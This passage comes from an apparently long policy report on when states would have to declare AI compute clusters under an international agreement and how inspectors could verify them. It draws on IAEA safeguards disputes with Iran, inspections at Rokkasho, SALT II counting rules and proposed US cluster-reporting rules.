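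By then Iran had resumed applying the modified code and stopped again, on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is firmer than the Legal Adviser was. It says that the failure to apply the code is contrary to both the safeguards agreement and Security Council resolutions that require Iran to apply it. The Board considers those resolutions to have applied again since 28 September 2025, which gives the IAEA a second legal argument, but Iran considers their return null and void.

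An AI agreement could avoid part of this problem by stating in its main text that missing a deadline in an annex breaches the agreement. It could also state that neither party may return to an earlier version of the annex while they disagree about it.

### Darkhovin

The planned power plant at Darkhovin shows how far apart the two deadlines can be. Iranian officials had publicly announced the government's decision to build it, and in December 2007 the IAEA asked for preliminary design information. Iran supplied this on 22 September 2009, saying that it wished to cooperate but had no legal duty to do so, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council resolutions* (2009). The filing described a 360-megawatt reactor, with construction to begin in 2011 and commissioning in 2015.

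Iran was at least 21 months late under the modified code but about five years early under the old one, assuming the first nuclear material was to arrive in the year of commissioning. So both sides could agree on every fact about Darkhovin and still disagree about whether Iran had broken a rule.

The project then fell far behind schedule. *Iran Failed to Declare New Nuclear Facility, IAEA Reports* (2024), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), describes satellite images from December 2023 in which the IAEA saw Iran breaking ground for a 360-megawatt reactor near Darkhovin. FDD, a think tank that was urging the Board to censure Iran, treats the reactor as an undeclared new facility and does not mention that Iran had described a reactor of the same size and type in 2009.

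The IAEA likewise reports that it has received no early design information for any of the new reactors Iran has announced, including this one. Yet by February 2026 the IAEA's list of declared facilities included the Karun Nuclear Power Plant at Darkhovin, which was in early construction and contained no nuclear material. Iran had therefore declared at least one plant well before the old deadline, though it still rejected the duty to declare early.

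The schedule in Iran's 2009 filing was out of date long before construction began. An AI agreement would have to specify how long a first notice stays valid and when a revived project counts as new.

### Fordow and the building without a purpose

On 21 September 2009, the day before the Darkhovin filing, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it had decided to build a new uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. It produces fuel for power reactors and, if continued far enough, material for bombs. The plant was already under construction at Fordow, about 20 km north of Qom. Iran planned to install about 3,000 centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium. Inspectors who visited in October found construction well advanced, though no centrifuges had arrived.

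The IAEA and Iran disagreed about when the project had begun. In a letter of 28 October, Iran said it had set up protected "contingency centers" for various organisations because of threats of military attack. Its atomic energy organisation wanted one of them as a backup in case an attack stopped enrichment at its main plant at Natanz. According to Iran, the organisation received the Fordow site, already "constructed and prepared", in the second half of 2007. Construction of the enrichment plant then started, with operation planned for 2011.

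Commercial satellite images gave the IAEA reason to question this account, because they showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006 onwards. Several member states had also alleged that design work started in 2006, and the detailed information they had supplied about the plant's design matched what the inspectors saw. The IAEA asked to see the original engineering drawings and to speak to the project manager and the designers.

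The difference between 2006 and 2007 matters because Iran changed its legal position in between. In 2006 it still accepted the modified code, so deciding to build that year without declaring it would have broken a rule Iran recognised. By the second half of 2007 it considered only the old deadline binding. For a plant due to operate in 2011, that deadline would have fallen in 2010 or 2011, so the letter of September 2009 was early by Iran's dates and its reading of the law.

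The IAEA could reach its conclusion without settling the dates because it held that the modified code had stayed in force throughout. That made the notice late even if Iran had decided to build in the second half of 2007.

The satellite images cannot show which account is right, because the early stages of a general shelter and a nuclear facility could look much the same from above. Iran may have dug the tunnels as a general shelter and found a nuclear use for them later. A deadline tied to the decision to build works badly in such a case, because the builders do not yet know that the site will have a nuclear use.

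Data center buildings raise the same problem, because a developer may build a hall before finding the tenant who will decide whether to fill it with AI chips or ordinary servers. The building that houses Colossus existed before anyone chose it for its present use, as did Fordow by Iran's account. A rule that covers only buildings intended for AI clusters would not require the owner of an empty hall to declare it, while a rule that covers every building that could hold a cluster would fill the register with warehouses and ordinary data centers.

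A building's equipment can reveal its purpose, but often only late in construction. At Fordow the inspectors saw mounting pads for centrifuges and the piping to connect them, which would make little sense in an ordinary shelter. The nearest equivalent in a data hall is the heavy power and cooling equipment that dense AI racks need, but a developer could leave this out until it has a tenant.

The IAEA's response to Iran suggests a better approach. To test Iran's account, the IAEA was prepared to treat 2007, when Iran's atomic energy organisation received the site, as the year of the decision, even though Iran said the site had already been built by then. An AI agreement could state that assigning an existing building to an AI cluster counts as a decision to build a cluster.

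Inspectors would still have to find out when the assignment took place, which satellite images cannot show. This is why the IAEA wanted the original drawings and interviews with the designers. An AI agreement could require developers to keep leases, board minutes and chip orders for inspectors to examine. A state determined to hide the date could forge or withhold these records, but it would have to keep them consistent with one another and with those held by foreign suppliers.

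### The Isfahan plant

Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the day the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The IAEA asked for immediate access and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2026), but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the IAEA cancelled the visit.

The IAEA has not seen the plant since. It asked again in February 2026 and offered to start with the design documents, either at the site or in Tehran. Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and that normal safeguards were untenable in the circumstances. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped its inspections. By early June its inspectors had returned only to the Bushehr power plant, the IAEA reported that month.

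In November 2026, 17 months after the declaration, the IAEA told its members in a confidential report that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats have told Reuters they believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but a senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

The plant nevertheless appears on the IAEA's list of declared facilities, under the heading "Isfahan". The IAEA's guidance allows a first notice to contain this little because the state is supposed to add details as the project develops. The first notice for an AI cluster should at least include coordinates, so that inspectors could watch the site by satellite if the state later refused them entry.

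A state that fears attack has a serious reason to resist declaring a site early. Iran said it built Fordow as a protected backup for Natanz, and both sites were hit in June 2025. In February 2026, Iran told the IAEA that normal safeguards would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations" while threats continued. The IAEA answered that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on the removal of perceived threats. The IAEA probably read the agreement correctly, but supplying a target's coordinates is still dangerous. Governments that come to regard their largest AI clusters as military assets could have the same fear, and a rule that requires a location years before completion would expose the clusters for longer.

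### What early notice changed

The table compares Iran's three notices with the deadlines under each code. The dates for the old code are calculated on the assumption that nuclear material would first arrive in the year Iran planned to commission or start operating the plant.

| Plant | Iran's notice | Due under the modified code | Due under the old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fordow | 21 September 2009 | 2007 by Iran's account, possibly 2006 | 2010 or 2011 |
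| Darkhovin | 22 September 2009 | December 2007 at the latest | 2014 or 2015 |
| Isfahan | 12 June 2025 | At the decision, date unknown | 180 days before first material, date unknown |

Under the old code, Iran would have met the deadlines for both Fordow and Darkhovin well before they fell due. It could have secretly brought an enrichment plant to an advanced stage of construction without missing a deadline. The modified code gave the IAEA grounds to object to the late notice without having to prove that the plant had a military purpose.

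The modified code also makes a satellite image of an undeclared plant more useful as evidence, because a state that has decided to build can no longer truthfully say, as it could under the old rule, that its declaration is not yet due. It can still claim that the building was meant for something else.

Early notice also has practical benefits when a state cooperates. Inspectors can plan their budgets, suggest design changes and arrange where to put their equipment before the walls go up, which can save the operator money as well. The IAEA warned in 2009 that without early information it had less time to plan safeguards and less confidence that no other plants were under construction. In June 2026, among states with significant nuclear activities under a comprehensive agreement, Iran was still the only one not applying the modified code. Such wide acceptance suggests that the practical objections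 of 1991 were manageable, though it doesn't prove that every other state reports on time.

The IAEA could not learn of Fordow through the rule while Iran kept silent about it. It learned about the plant's earlier history from satellite images and information from member states. A deadline also could not get inspectors into Isfahan or show them where the plant there was. After Fordow, Iran assured the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation, and that it would report any future ones "according to Iran's obligations to the Agency". The two sides had disagreed since 2007 about what those obligations were, so the assurance left open whether Iran would report the next plant when it decided to build it or six months before the plant received nuclear material.

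## Setting the declaration dates for an AI cluster

A declaration could be due when a developer approves a cluster, when technicians commission it, or when a measurement shows it running above the threshold. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, want violations to produce early, reliable warning signs, where "early" means before a state gains a meaningful advantage from breaking the rules. A missed deadline can be such a sign only if the deadline falls early enough and outsiders can tell that it has passed.

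### The case for planned capacity

The argument for filing at approval is that inspectors need time to prepare before the chips are running. It assumes that outsiders can check a plan. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect states to be able to broadly follow each other's investments in computing and power without cooperation, so a new 112 MW substation with no matching filing would raise questions. The argument also assumes that a wrong forecast does little harm because the state can correct it later.

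This last assumption is the easiest to challenge. A developer may ask for power in three places and build in only one, which would leave two clusters on the register that will never exist. Inspectors would waste time on them, and a state with something to hide might welcome the extra entries. If the agreement also limited each state's total computing, a state could declare clusters it never meant to build in order to reserve room under the limit.

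A drafter can answer most of this by defining approval as a commitment of money. A request for power would not count as approval, but the first signed power contract, building contract or chip order would. Any one of them should be enough, since Colossus was running before xAI had approval for most of its grid power. This answer is weaker for a limit on computing, where planned capacity should not count until the chips are installed.

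### The case for commissioning

An agreement about computing could reasonably count a cluster from commissioning, when it is first able to compute. Before then, the state has only a building and equipment that does not yet work as a cluster. Commissioning also provides good evidence, because the builder and the owner both have commercial reasons to keep the test results, and inspectors can attend the tests.

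But the operator chooses the date and can use the cluster before then. Suppose the operator of the model site's Hall 1 postpones formal acceptance until full power arrives in month 20. From month 16 the hall has 14 MW, enough for 10,000 H100s. Running continuously at 70% of their peak rate, these chips would perform about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in four months, about 70 times the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. Real jobs are interrupted and seldom sustain the rate reached in tests, but even a tenth of that total would be well over the limit.

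A tighter definition removes this gap. Commissioning could mean formal acceptance, the first job that is not a test, or the thirtieth day after the first chips receive power, whichever is earliest. At the model site, this moves the date earlier, to month 16.

However commissioning is defined, though, a declaration made at that point would give inspectors little warning. NVIDIA says Colossus took only 19 days to go from first rack to training. Commissioning is therefore better suited to confirming an earlier declaration than to making the first one.

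### The case for measured peak

A rule based on measured peak performance needs no forecasts, so cancelled projects never enter the register. It treats two clusters alike if they perform alike, even if their chips have different ratings. It also captures later changes, including performance gains from better software without any new hardware.

Its weakness is that a cluster can do a lot of work before it is declared. By the time the model site is measured above 15,000 H100-equivalents in month 23, Hall 1 could have performed about 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at its tested rate. If the state reports measured peaks once a year and files in month 27, the site's total could reach 4.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> by then. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a missed deadline, because only the operator has a record of when the cluster crossed the threshold.

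The rule could require a test within 30 days of first power and use installed capacity until the result is ready. This would work, but the declaration date would then depend on the chips and their power supply, and the measurement would only provide a number. Measured peak is therefore better suited to an annual update.

### Cancelled projects and changed orders

If projects must be declared from approval, the register will include some that shrink, stall or never open. Crusoe cut the number of buildings at Goodnight, and a change like that only requires lowering the declared figure. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater, and a paused site should stay on the register because work can resume quickly if the shell and power supply are already in place. When a tenant pulls out, as Microsoft did at Loughton, the landowner may find another tenant, so the notice should name whoever still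 controls the site and its power contract.

Inspectors cannot tell from silence which of these has happened. The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would have required a company that had reported a cluster, and had nothing further to report, to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop reporting. An AI agreement could require similar confirmations for cancelled projects and treat any later revival as a new project, which would have avoided the doubt over Iran's long-delayed reactor at Darkhovin.

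The chips ordered for a cancelled project will probably go to another site, as xAI's larger expansion went to Colossus 2 instead of the original Memphis site. A cancellation notice should therefore state what will happen to the chip order, so inspectors know where to expect the next filing.

A developer might also keep the site but change the chips. If the model site's developer switched Hall 2 from H100s to B200s and used the same amount of power, the planned total would rise 18%, from 80,000 to about 94,000 H100-equivalents, and the building would look the same from outside.

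The agreement needs to specify how large a change requires a new filing. American and Soviet negotiators similarly had to decide in 1979 how far a missile could change before it counted as a new type, and they settled on a difference of more than 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. For a plan that is still developing, a 10% threshold is probably more workable, with a separate duty to report any change of chip model.

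### The American reporting rule

The United States nearly adopted a rule of this kind. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to AI companies in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September.

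The proposal covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for AI training and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. Companies would have notified Commerce by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing anything they planned for the following six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for clusters or for AI models, which the rule also covered. It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, which suggests that reporting plans need not take much time.

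Reaching the threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. The first phase of Colossus, finished nine days before Commerce published the proposal, had 100,000 and so fell 1% short. But the proposal did not specify a number format, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits, so roughly 50,000 would be enough at that precision. xAI and Commerce could therefore have disagreed about whether the rule covered the cluster.

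The six-month look-ahead is also ambiguous, because the proposal did not define "developing" a cluster. Suppose Commerce had set the threshold low enough to include the model site, and month 0 begins on 1 January. If developing a cluster includes constructing it, and work starts within six months, the first notice is due on 15 January of year 1. If it means bringing the cluster into operation, the first notice is due a year later, on 15 January of year 2, because that is the first notice whose look-ahead includes month 16.

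The quarterly dates would have worked fairly well for fast construction. They are at most 92 days apart, so if a project takes 122 days from decision to first job, at least one date always falls 30 days or more before that job. Only a project completed in about three months or less could start and finish between two dates.

The rule never took effect. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the 2023 order as "now-repealed", and Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the proposal.

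### Dates in other AI laws and proposals

Article 52 of the European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The Act presumes such risk when a model's training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

This duty falls on the company that provides the model, so a cluster owner who only rents out chips has nothing to file. At its tested rate, the model site's Hall 1 could pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a little over eight days, well inside the two weeks. A cluster rule could therefore usefully borrow the phrase about knowing in advance. A developer who has ordered 20,000 H100s knows long before plugging them in that the hall will exceed 15,000 H100-equivalents.

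A White House order of July 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, also uses planned capacity, but to decide which projects can get faster permits. It covers projects that need more than 100 MW of new load for AI. The model site would qualify at 112 MW, although none of its 28 MW halls would qualify alone. A developer therefore has a reason to describe the whole project when seeking faster permits, but only one hall when trying to avoid a declaration. Inspectors could compare the permit application with what the developer reports to them.

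In early 2026 the US Commerce Department drafted an export rule that would have tied chip licences to planned computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The government withdrew the draft in March. Freifeld (2026) quotes no official explanation, but reports that a former official thought the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration.

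The MIRI treaty draft sets the most detailed dates for existing clusters. Scher and colleagues would give states 120 days from entry into force to register every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility. States would then update the register at least every 90 days. Article V sets no separate date for a site under construction, but it requires 14 days' notice before any AI chips are moved, and the treaty's technical body must approve the transfer.

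For a new site, that notice could be the first the body hears of it. Colossus took 19 days from first rack to training. At that pace, 14 days' notice would give inspectors about five weeks between the notice and the start of training, ignoring time in transit. This short period is easier to accept because approval is also required, so the body can hold the chips back until it is ready. A treaty that required only notice would need a longer notice period.

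Scher and colleagues also suggest declaring existing sites in order of size, largest first. States would declare and centralise data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days, and smaller ones later. Colossus would be due by day 10 and a finished model site by day 40. This order would let inspectors begin with a short list while intelligence services improved their search for smaller sites.

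A staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips. The risk is greatest for clusters that are easier to conceal, because their owners get the extra weeks, whereas foreign intelligence services probably already know about the largest sites. A drafter could reduce the risk by requiring a short list of all sites, with coordinates and chip counts, by day 10. The later deadlines would then apply only to the details and to moving the chips.

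### What SALT II counted

The United States and the Soviet Union had to decide when an unfinished weapon should count towards a limit. Their 1979 treaty, SALT II, initially allowed each side a total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. Each country checked the other with satellites and other remote methods, so a weapon had to start counting at an event that these methods could detect.

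In the American Presidency Project's text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, Article VI applied the limits to weapons "in the final stage of construction" as well as to those in service. Missile launchers on a submarine reached this stage when the submarine began sea trials. Other weapons assembled in a plant, such as bombers, reached it when they left the plant. A missile silo under conversion counted when the work first "definitely" showed the silo's new purpose. New silos had an even earlier cutoff, because the treaty banned starting to build them.

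Such late events create a loophole, because a country could build several submarines, stop just short of sea trials and then finish them all at once. Article IV therefore prohibited having more weapons under construction than a normal schedule would require, and Article XV banned deliberate concealment. The negotiators defined a normal schedule by each side's past or present practice. That standard would soon be out of date for AI, because new sites keep getting larger.

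Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Their negotiators had at least found counting events that two hostile governments would accept.

An AI cluster has no obvious equivalent of sea trials, because it can do all its work in the room where technicians assembled it, while a submarine has to leave the yard to be useful. A cluster's cooling plant is visible from above, but it appears before the chips do and may serve ordinary servers. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images promising because chips give off so much heat, but they note that an operator could hide the heat by building underground or pumping it into a large body of water. The heat also appears only once the equipment is running.

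The closest match is probably the rule for bombers, because racks of AI chips also leave a plant. The supplier, the carrier and often a customs office record the shipment, so people other than the operator know when the first racks reach the site. This makes arrival a better trigger for the declaration than any event inside the hall. It works less well for a state that makes its own chips, where inspectors would need access to the factories.

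### The model site's filing calendar

The table applies several possible rules to the model site, with month 0 starting on 1 January of year 1. First operation is at the start of month 16, when half of Hall 1 has power. The entry for the American proposal assumes a lower threshold and the narrower meaning of "developing". The annual report is due 90 days after the end of the year, the same deadline that the Chemical Weapons Convention sets for declarations of past activities.

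| Rule | Filing due | Date | Compared with first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the decision | Month 0 | 1 January, year 1 | 16 months before |
| 180 days before first operation | Month 10 | 2 November, year 1 | 6 months before |
| American proposal of 2024 | Month 12 | 15 January, year 2 | 3½ months before |
| MIRI draft, 14 days before chips move | Month 15 | Mid-April, year 2 | About 2 weeks before |
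| Formal acceptance at full power | Month 20 | 1 September, year 2 | 4 months after |
| Annual report of measured peak | Month 27 | 31 March, year 3 | 11 months after |

The gap between the earliest and latest filings is more than two years. A one-month delay can also push the annual report back by a year. Hall 2 brings the measured capacity above the threshold in December of year 2, so the state reports it by the following March. If Hall 2 opened one month later, capacity would cross the threshold in year 3, and the report would not be due until month 39. A developer with a reason to wait could get that extra year by postponing a test from December to January.

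The date 180 days before first operation has a different problem, which is that it depends on a forecast. If the developer expects to open in month 20 but power arrives early and the cluster opens sooner, the filing is late through no one's fault. If the opening is delayed, the state has filed too early, which does no harm.

### An illustrative schedule

Planned capacity, commissioning and measured peak each suit a different filing, so a rule can use all three. The schedule below is an illustration. No AI agreement contains it, and the numbers of days are negotiable.

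| Filing | Deadline | Model site |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 14 days after approval or the start of work on site, whichever is earlier | Month 0 |
| Detail | 60 days before the first AI chips arrive | Month 14 |
| Confirmation | 7 days after commissioning, by the "whichever is earliest" definition | Month 16 |
| Annual update | 90 days after the end of the calendar year | Month 15, then month 27 |

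"Approval" here means the first commitment of money, or the assignment of an existing building to an AI cluster. The outline needs little more than a location, an owner and a planned capacity. The year 1 annual update only confirms that the project is continuing, and the year 2 update includes the measured peak.

Between these dates, the state would report within 14 days if planned capacity changed by more than 10%, if the developer chose a different chip model, or if the project stopped. If a change meant the chips would arrive earlier, the state would need to report it sooner, perhaps within three days.

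The schedule gives inspectors at least one deadline they can check from outside at each stage. Construction is visible from above, so inspectors can see if it starts before the operator files an outline. Chip suppliers can say when they shipped racks to a site that has no detailed filing. The confirmation stage depends most on the operator's honesty, but by then inspectors know about the site and can ask to be present.

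### A site built in four months

The schedule is harder to meet at a hypothetical site modelled on Colossus. The developer takes over an existing building on day 0, the first racks arrive on day 101, and the first large job starts on day 120. A rule requiring notice 180 days before first operation would require filing on day −60, two months before anyone had decided to build. The developer could comply only by filing on day 0 and leaving the finished cluster idle until day 180.

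Under the illustrative schedule, the outline is due by day 14, which is 106 days before the first job. The detailed filing is due by day 41, and the confirmation by day 127. The developer can meet all these deadlines without slowing down. The developer may still be changing the network on day 41, so it should be allowed to include estimates in the detailed filing if it marks them as such and corrects them before the chips receive power.

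The schedule fails if the project speeds up. Suppose the developer learns on day 50 that the racks will arrive on day 70. The detailed filing was then due by day 10, before the developer had any reason to send it. If the developer only has to file quickly after learning of the change, and does so on day 53, inspectors have 17 days before the racks arrive. Every developer would also learn that a sudden early delivery shortens the notice period.

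A stricter rule would keep the chips switched off until 60 days after the detailed filing. In this case that is day 113, so the racks would sit idle for 43 days. At the price Scher and colleagues use, about $31,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost roughly $3.1 billion. If the chips have a working life of four years, the delay would waste about $90 million of their value. Developers would object strongly, but the potential loss would give them a good reason to file early.

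Inspectors could end the wait early if they had visited the site and had no further questions. The wait would matter most for a finished hall that already has power and cooling, where racks might arrive within days of the decision to fill it. The outline and the detailed filing would then fall due together, and the waiting period would be the only warning inspectors got.

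## Checking a cluster during construction and at commissioning

Someone has to check that a declaration matches the building. The IAEA does this at nuclear plants through *design information verification*, in which inspectors visit a facility to check that it matches, and continues to match, the design its state has filed. A similar procedure would suit AI clusters, because their pipes, cables and power equipment are easiest to inspect before racks fill the hall.

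### How the IAEA checks a design

The state files the design information questionnaire, then adds drawings, process maps and equipment specifications as the design develops. IAEA staff first examine these on paper and decide which parts of the plant they need to see and where to put cameras and seals. They also list the essential equipment, without which the plant could not run as declared. For an AI cluster, the list would probably include transformers, cooling units and network switches.

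According to the IAEA's guide for states on supporting its inspections, this examination begins long before builders pour concrete. Inspectors visit during construction and commissioning, then throughout the plant's operation, modification and closure. They can see more of the plant on these visits than on routine inspections, which cover only agreed points.

The IAEA carried out 676 such visits in the year to June 2022, alongside 2,262 inspections, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Because a plant can change between visits, the state also has to keep its filing up to date. Draft regulations from the UK government would require an operator to file new preliminary design information as soon as it decides to change a plant's purpose, type or design capacity.

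### The dispute over access at Arak

Iran and the IAEA disagreed about whether inspectors could visit a plant that was years away from operating. In April 2007, two weeks after returning to the old deadline for declaring new plants, Iran wrote that an inspection of its heavy-water research reactor at Arak was unjustified because the reactor was still at a preliminary stage of construction.

The IAEA's Legal Adviser rejected this argument in March 2009. Code 3.1 sets the deadline for a state to send design information, but the right to check that information comes from Article 48 of Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran had already filed a design for Arak, so the IAEA had a continuous right to verify it, regardless of how far construction had progressed or whether the site held any nuclear material.

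The Legal Adviser also gave a practical reason for early visits. Inspectors need to make sure nobody builds in a hidden route for removing nuclear material. The design for Arak included large shielded rooms suitable for reprocessing (separating plutonium from used fuel). These rooms would be harder to monitor if inspectors first saw them after completion.

Iran's legal position was weaker here than in the dispute over deadlines, because the Legal Adviser found that refusing access was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. Iran had some reason to suspect the purpose of the visits, since the Legal Adviser acknowledged that they would also help the IAEA report on whether Iran had obeyed demands to suspend its heavy-water work. Inspectors visited Arak on 7 November 2009 and found that construction was continuing.

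An AI agreement should state that the right to visit starts with the first filing, whether or not chips are present. Otherwise an operator could argue, as Iran did, that an unfinished hall contains nothing to inspect.

### Fordow before the centrifuges

The inspection of the Fordow enrichment plant in October 2009 shows how much inspectors can learn from a plant before its main machines are installed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), Iran agreed on 4 October, two weeks after declaring the plant, to let inspectors visit, and sent a preliminary questionnaire with a letter dated 18 October. The IAEA commented on the questionnaire at a meeting in Tehran on 25 October, inspected the plant on 26 and 27 October, and received a revised questionnaire on 28 October.

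Iran let the inspectors into every area. They looked over the plant, photographed the pipework and other process equipment, and took environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear material. The centrifuge mounting pads, main and branch pipes, water pipes, electrical cables and cabinets were in place, but none of these were connected yet. A separate building held transformers and water chillers.

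The inspectors confirmed from this equipment that the plant matched Iran's filing. The plant would hold 16 *cascades*, groups of centrifuges joined by pipes, with about 3,000 machines. That total is approximate, since 16 cascades of 164 machines each, the size used at Natanz, would hold only 2,624.

The pads and pipes showed how many machines would fit but not how much uranium they could enrich. Iran said it planned to install only its IR-1 centrifuges but could reconfigure the plant for more advanced types. A data hall's computing capacity is uncertain in the same way, because newer chips can use the space and power supply meant for older ones.

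Inspectors reached Fordow five weeks after Iran declared it. If Colossus had been declared when its first rack arrived, inspectors would have reached it, after the same delay, about two weeks after training began.

### Verification throughout construction at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan, which will process up to 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, is probably the best-documented case of verification throughout construction. Construction began in 1993, and the operator originally expected to finish by 1997, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant*. In June 2025 the operator hoped to complete it in fiscal 2026 (The Nation, *N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant in Northeastern Japan Shown to Press*, 2025). Inspectors at an AI site would not have years to do their work, as they did at Rokkasho.

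The IAEA started preparing in 1987 and received preliminary design information very early. This information helped the agency plan visits and staffing but had little effect on the design. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) explains that the operator's contracts made changes very difficult and that the IAEA could not yet say in detail what it needed. An AI inspectorate would need to publish its standard requirements before the first filings arrive, or early notice would again do little to change designs.

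The inspectors could not check everything, so they ranked the plant's features by importance. They checked all of the most important ones and only a small random share of the least important. They judged just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of tanks to be relevant. Each tank needed calibration, a test that relates instrument readings to the volume of liquid inside. The inspectors monitored three full calibration runs for the most important tanks, watched at least one for others, and relied on the operator's data for the rest.

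Inspectors also had to make sure that nobody altered a feature they had already checked. Some rooms in the plant would become inaccessible once radioactive material arrived, so inspectors rechecked random parts of them just before workers closed them permanently. Ehinger and Johnson (2009) admit in *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* that such efforts to keep track of changes did not always succeed.

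At the IAEA's request, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed a laser scanner to detect changes. Jung, Lebrun and colleagues, in *Modern Safeguards Tools for Efficient and Effective Design Information Verification*, describe how it works:

1. Inspectors scan a room from several positions, because objects hide one another.
2. Software combines the scans into a three-dimensional reference model, accurate to the millimetre.
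3. Inspectors compare this model with the operator's drawings.
4. On a later visit they scan the room again, and the software marks anything that has moved by more than a chosen distance.

The second scan can be made from a different position and even with a different type of scanner. The main difficulty at Rokkasho, as of 2010, was that inspectors could not take the equipment back into contaminated areas, a problem data halls do not have. The method has also worked over a long construction period. *A Decade of 3D Laser Scanning for Design Information Verification* (Sanchez-Belenguer, Wolfart and colleagues, 2025) reports its use since 2014 at Onkalo, a Finnish underground repository for spent fuel. Inspectors there use fixed scanners after each tunnel section is excavated and faster mobile scanners to look for later changes.

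Commissioning at Rokkasho revealed a fault that earlier checks had missed. The operator had built an exact copy of the tank that measures incoming dissolved fuel and tested the copy before installing the real tank. During commissioning, air bubbles collected under protective sheaths inside the real tank and distorted its pressure readings. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, which was slow and expensive. Tests on a sample rack could similarly miss a fault that appears only when the whole AI cluster runs.

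### What to file and check at a data center

The table applies this procedure to the model site and the illustrative filing schedule described earlier.

| Stage | The operator files | Inspectors can check | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, month 0 | Owner, coordinates, planned capacity, assumed chip model | Permits, contracts, satellite images | Final chip model and user |
| Shell, power and cooling, before month 14 | Substation and cooling capacity, hall drawings | Rating plates, cooling units, hall dimensions, underground ducts | Whether the hall will hold AI chips |
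| Detail, month 14 | Chip order, rack positions, cable routes, list of switches | Floor layout, power and coolant connections, cable trays | Whether technicians will follow the plan |
| Racks installed, month 16 | Serial numbers by rack, cabling as built | A sample of chips and cables, supplier's shipping list | Chips kept elsewhere |
| Full power, month 20 | Expected benchmark score and power use | Witnessed benchmark, meter readings | Best performance the cluster could reach |
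| Repeat visits | Changes since the last visit | New scans, seals, another sample of chips | Changes made and reversed between visits |

**Substation and cooling capacity.** Inspectors can read the transformer ratings and calculate how much heat the cooling units can remove. At the model site, each hall should have about 28 MW for computing equipment. If inspectors found 50 MW, they would ask what the rest was for. The operator might have an innocent reason, such as keeping spare equipment in case of failure, so the filing should say how much of the capacity is backup.

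**Rack positions and cable routes.** If each rack holds four eight-chip servers, Hall 1's 20,000 chips would need 625 racks, and inspectors could count the places prepared for them, much as they counted positions at Fordow. They should also follow the cable trays and look for ducts leading to other buildings, since these could join two declared clusters into one. The ducts are easiest to find before workers fill the trenches. Ground-penetrating radar can find some buried structures later, but Jung and colleagues put its reach at up to 15 metres in dry, sandy soil and sometimes less than one metre in wet clay.

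The number of ports on a cluster's network switches limits how many chips can exchange data at full speed. With one port per chip, a standard two-layer network of 64-port switches can connect up to 2,048 chips, and a third layer raises the limit to 65,536. The purchase order for switches can therefore show whether an operator is preparing one large cluster or several small ones. However, technicians can recable a finished hall, so a correct cabling diagram may soon be out of date.

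Inspectors can compare chip serial numbers with the supplier's shipping list. Collecting them through the operator's software is quick, but the operator could falsify the results, so inspectors should also open some of the servers. If 31 of the 625 racks (5%) contained faster chips than the operator declared, checking 57 random racks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 6 racks did, inspectors would have to check 245 for the same chance. A laser scan would not detect the substituted servers if they had the same casing as the declared ones.

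In a witnessed benchmark, inspectors watch the operator run an agreed test on the whole cluster. If the operator declared 20,000 H100s and the score exceeds their combined peak rating, the declaration is false. A lower score proves much less, so inspectors should also read the site's power meters during the test. If the computing equipment drew 34 MW when the declared chips should need only 28 MW, something other than those chips would be running.

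The operator should file its expected score and power use before seeing the inspectors' readings. Johnson and Ehinger explain that the IAEA's policy at Rokkasho was normally to withhold its measurements until the operator had made its declaration, because the operator might otherwise adjust its figures to match.

### Fitting monitoring equipment before the racks arrive

An agreement may also require permanent equipment that monitors the cluster between visits. Baker and colleagues describe three kinds, each best installed at a different time.

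| Equipment | Cheapest time to add it | Adding it later |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips, which can log their activity | When the developer orders the chips | May require replacing the chips |
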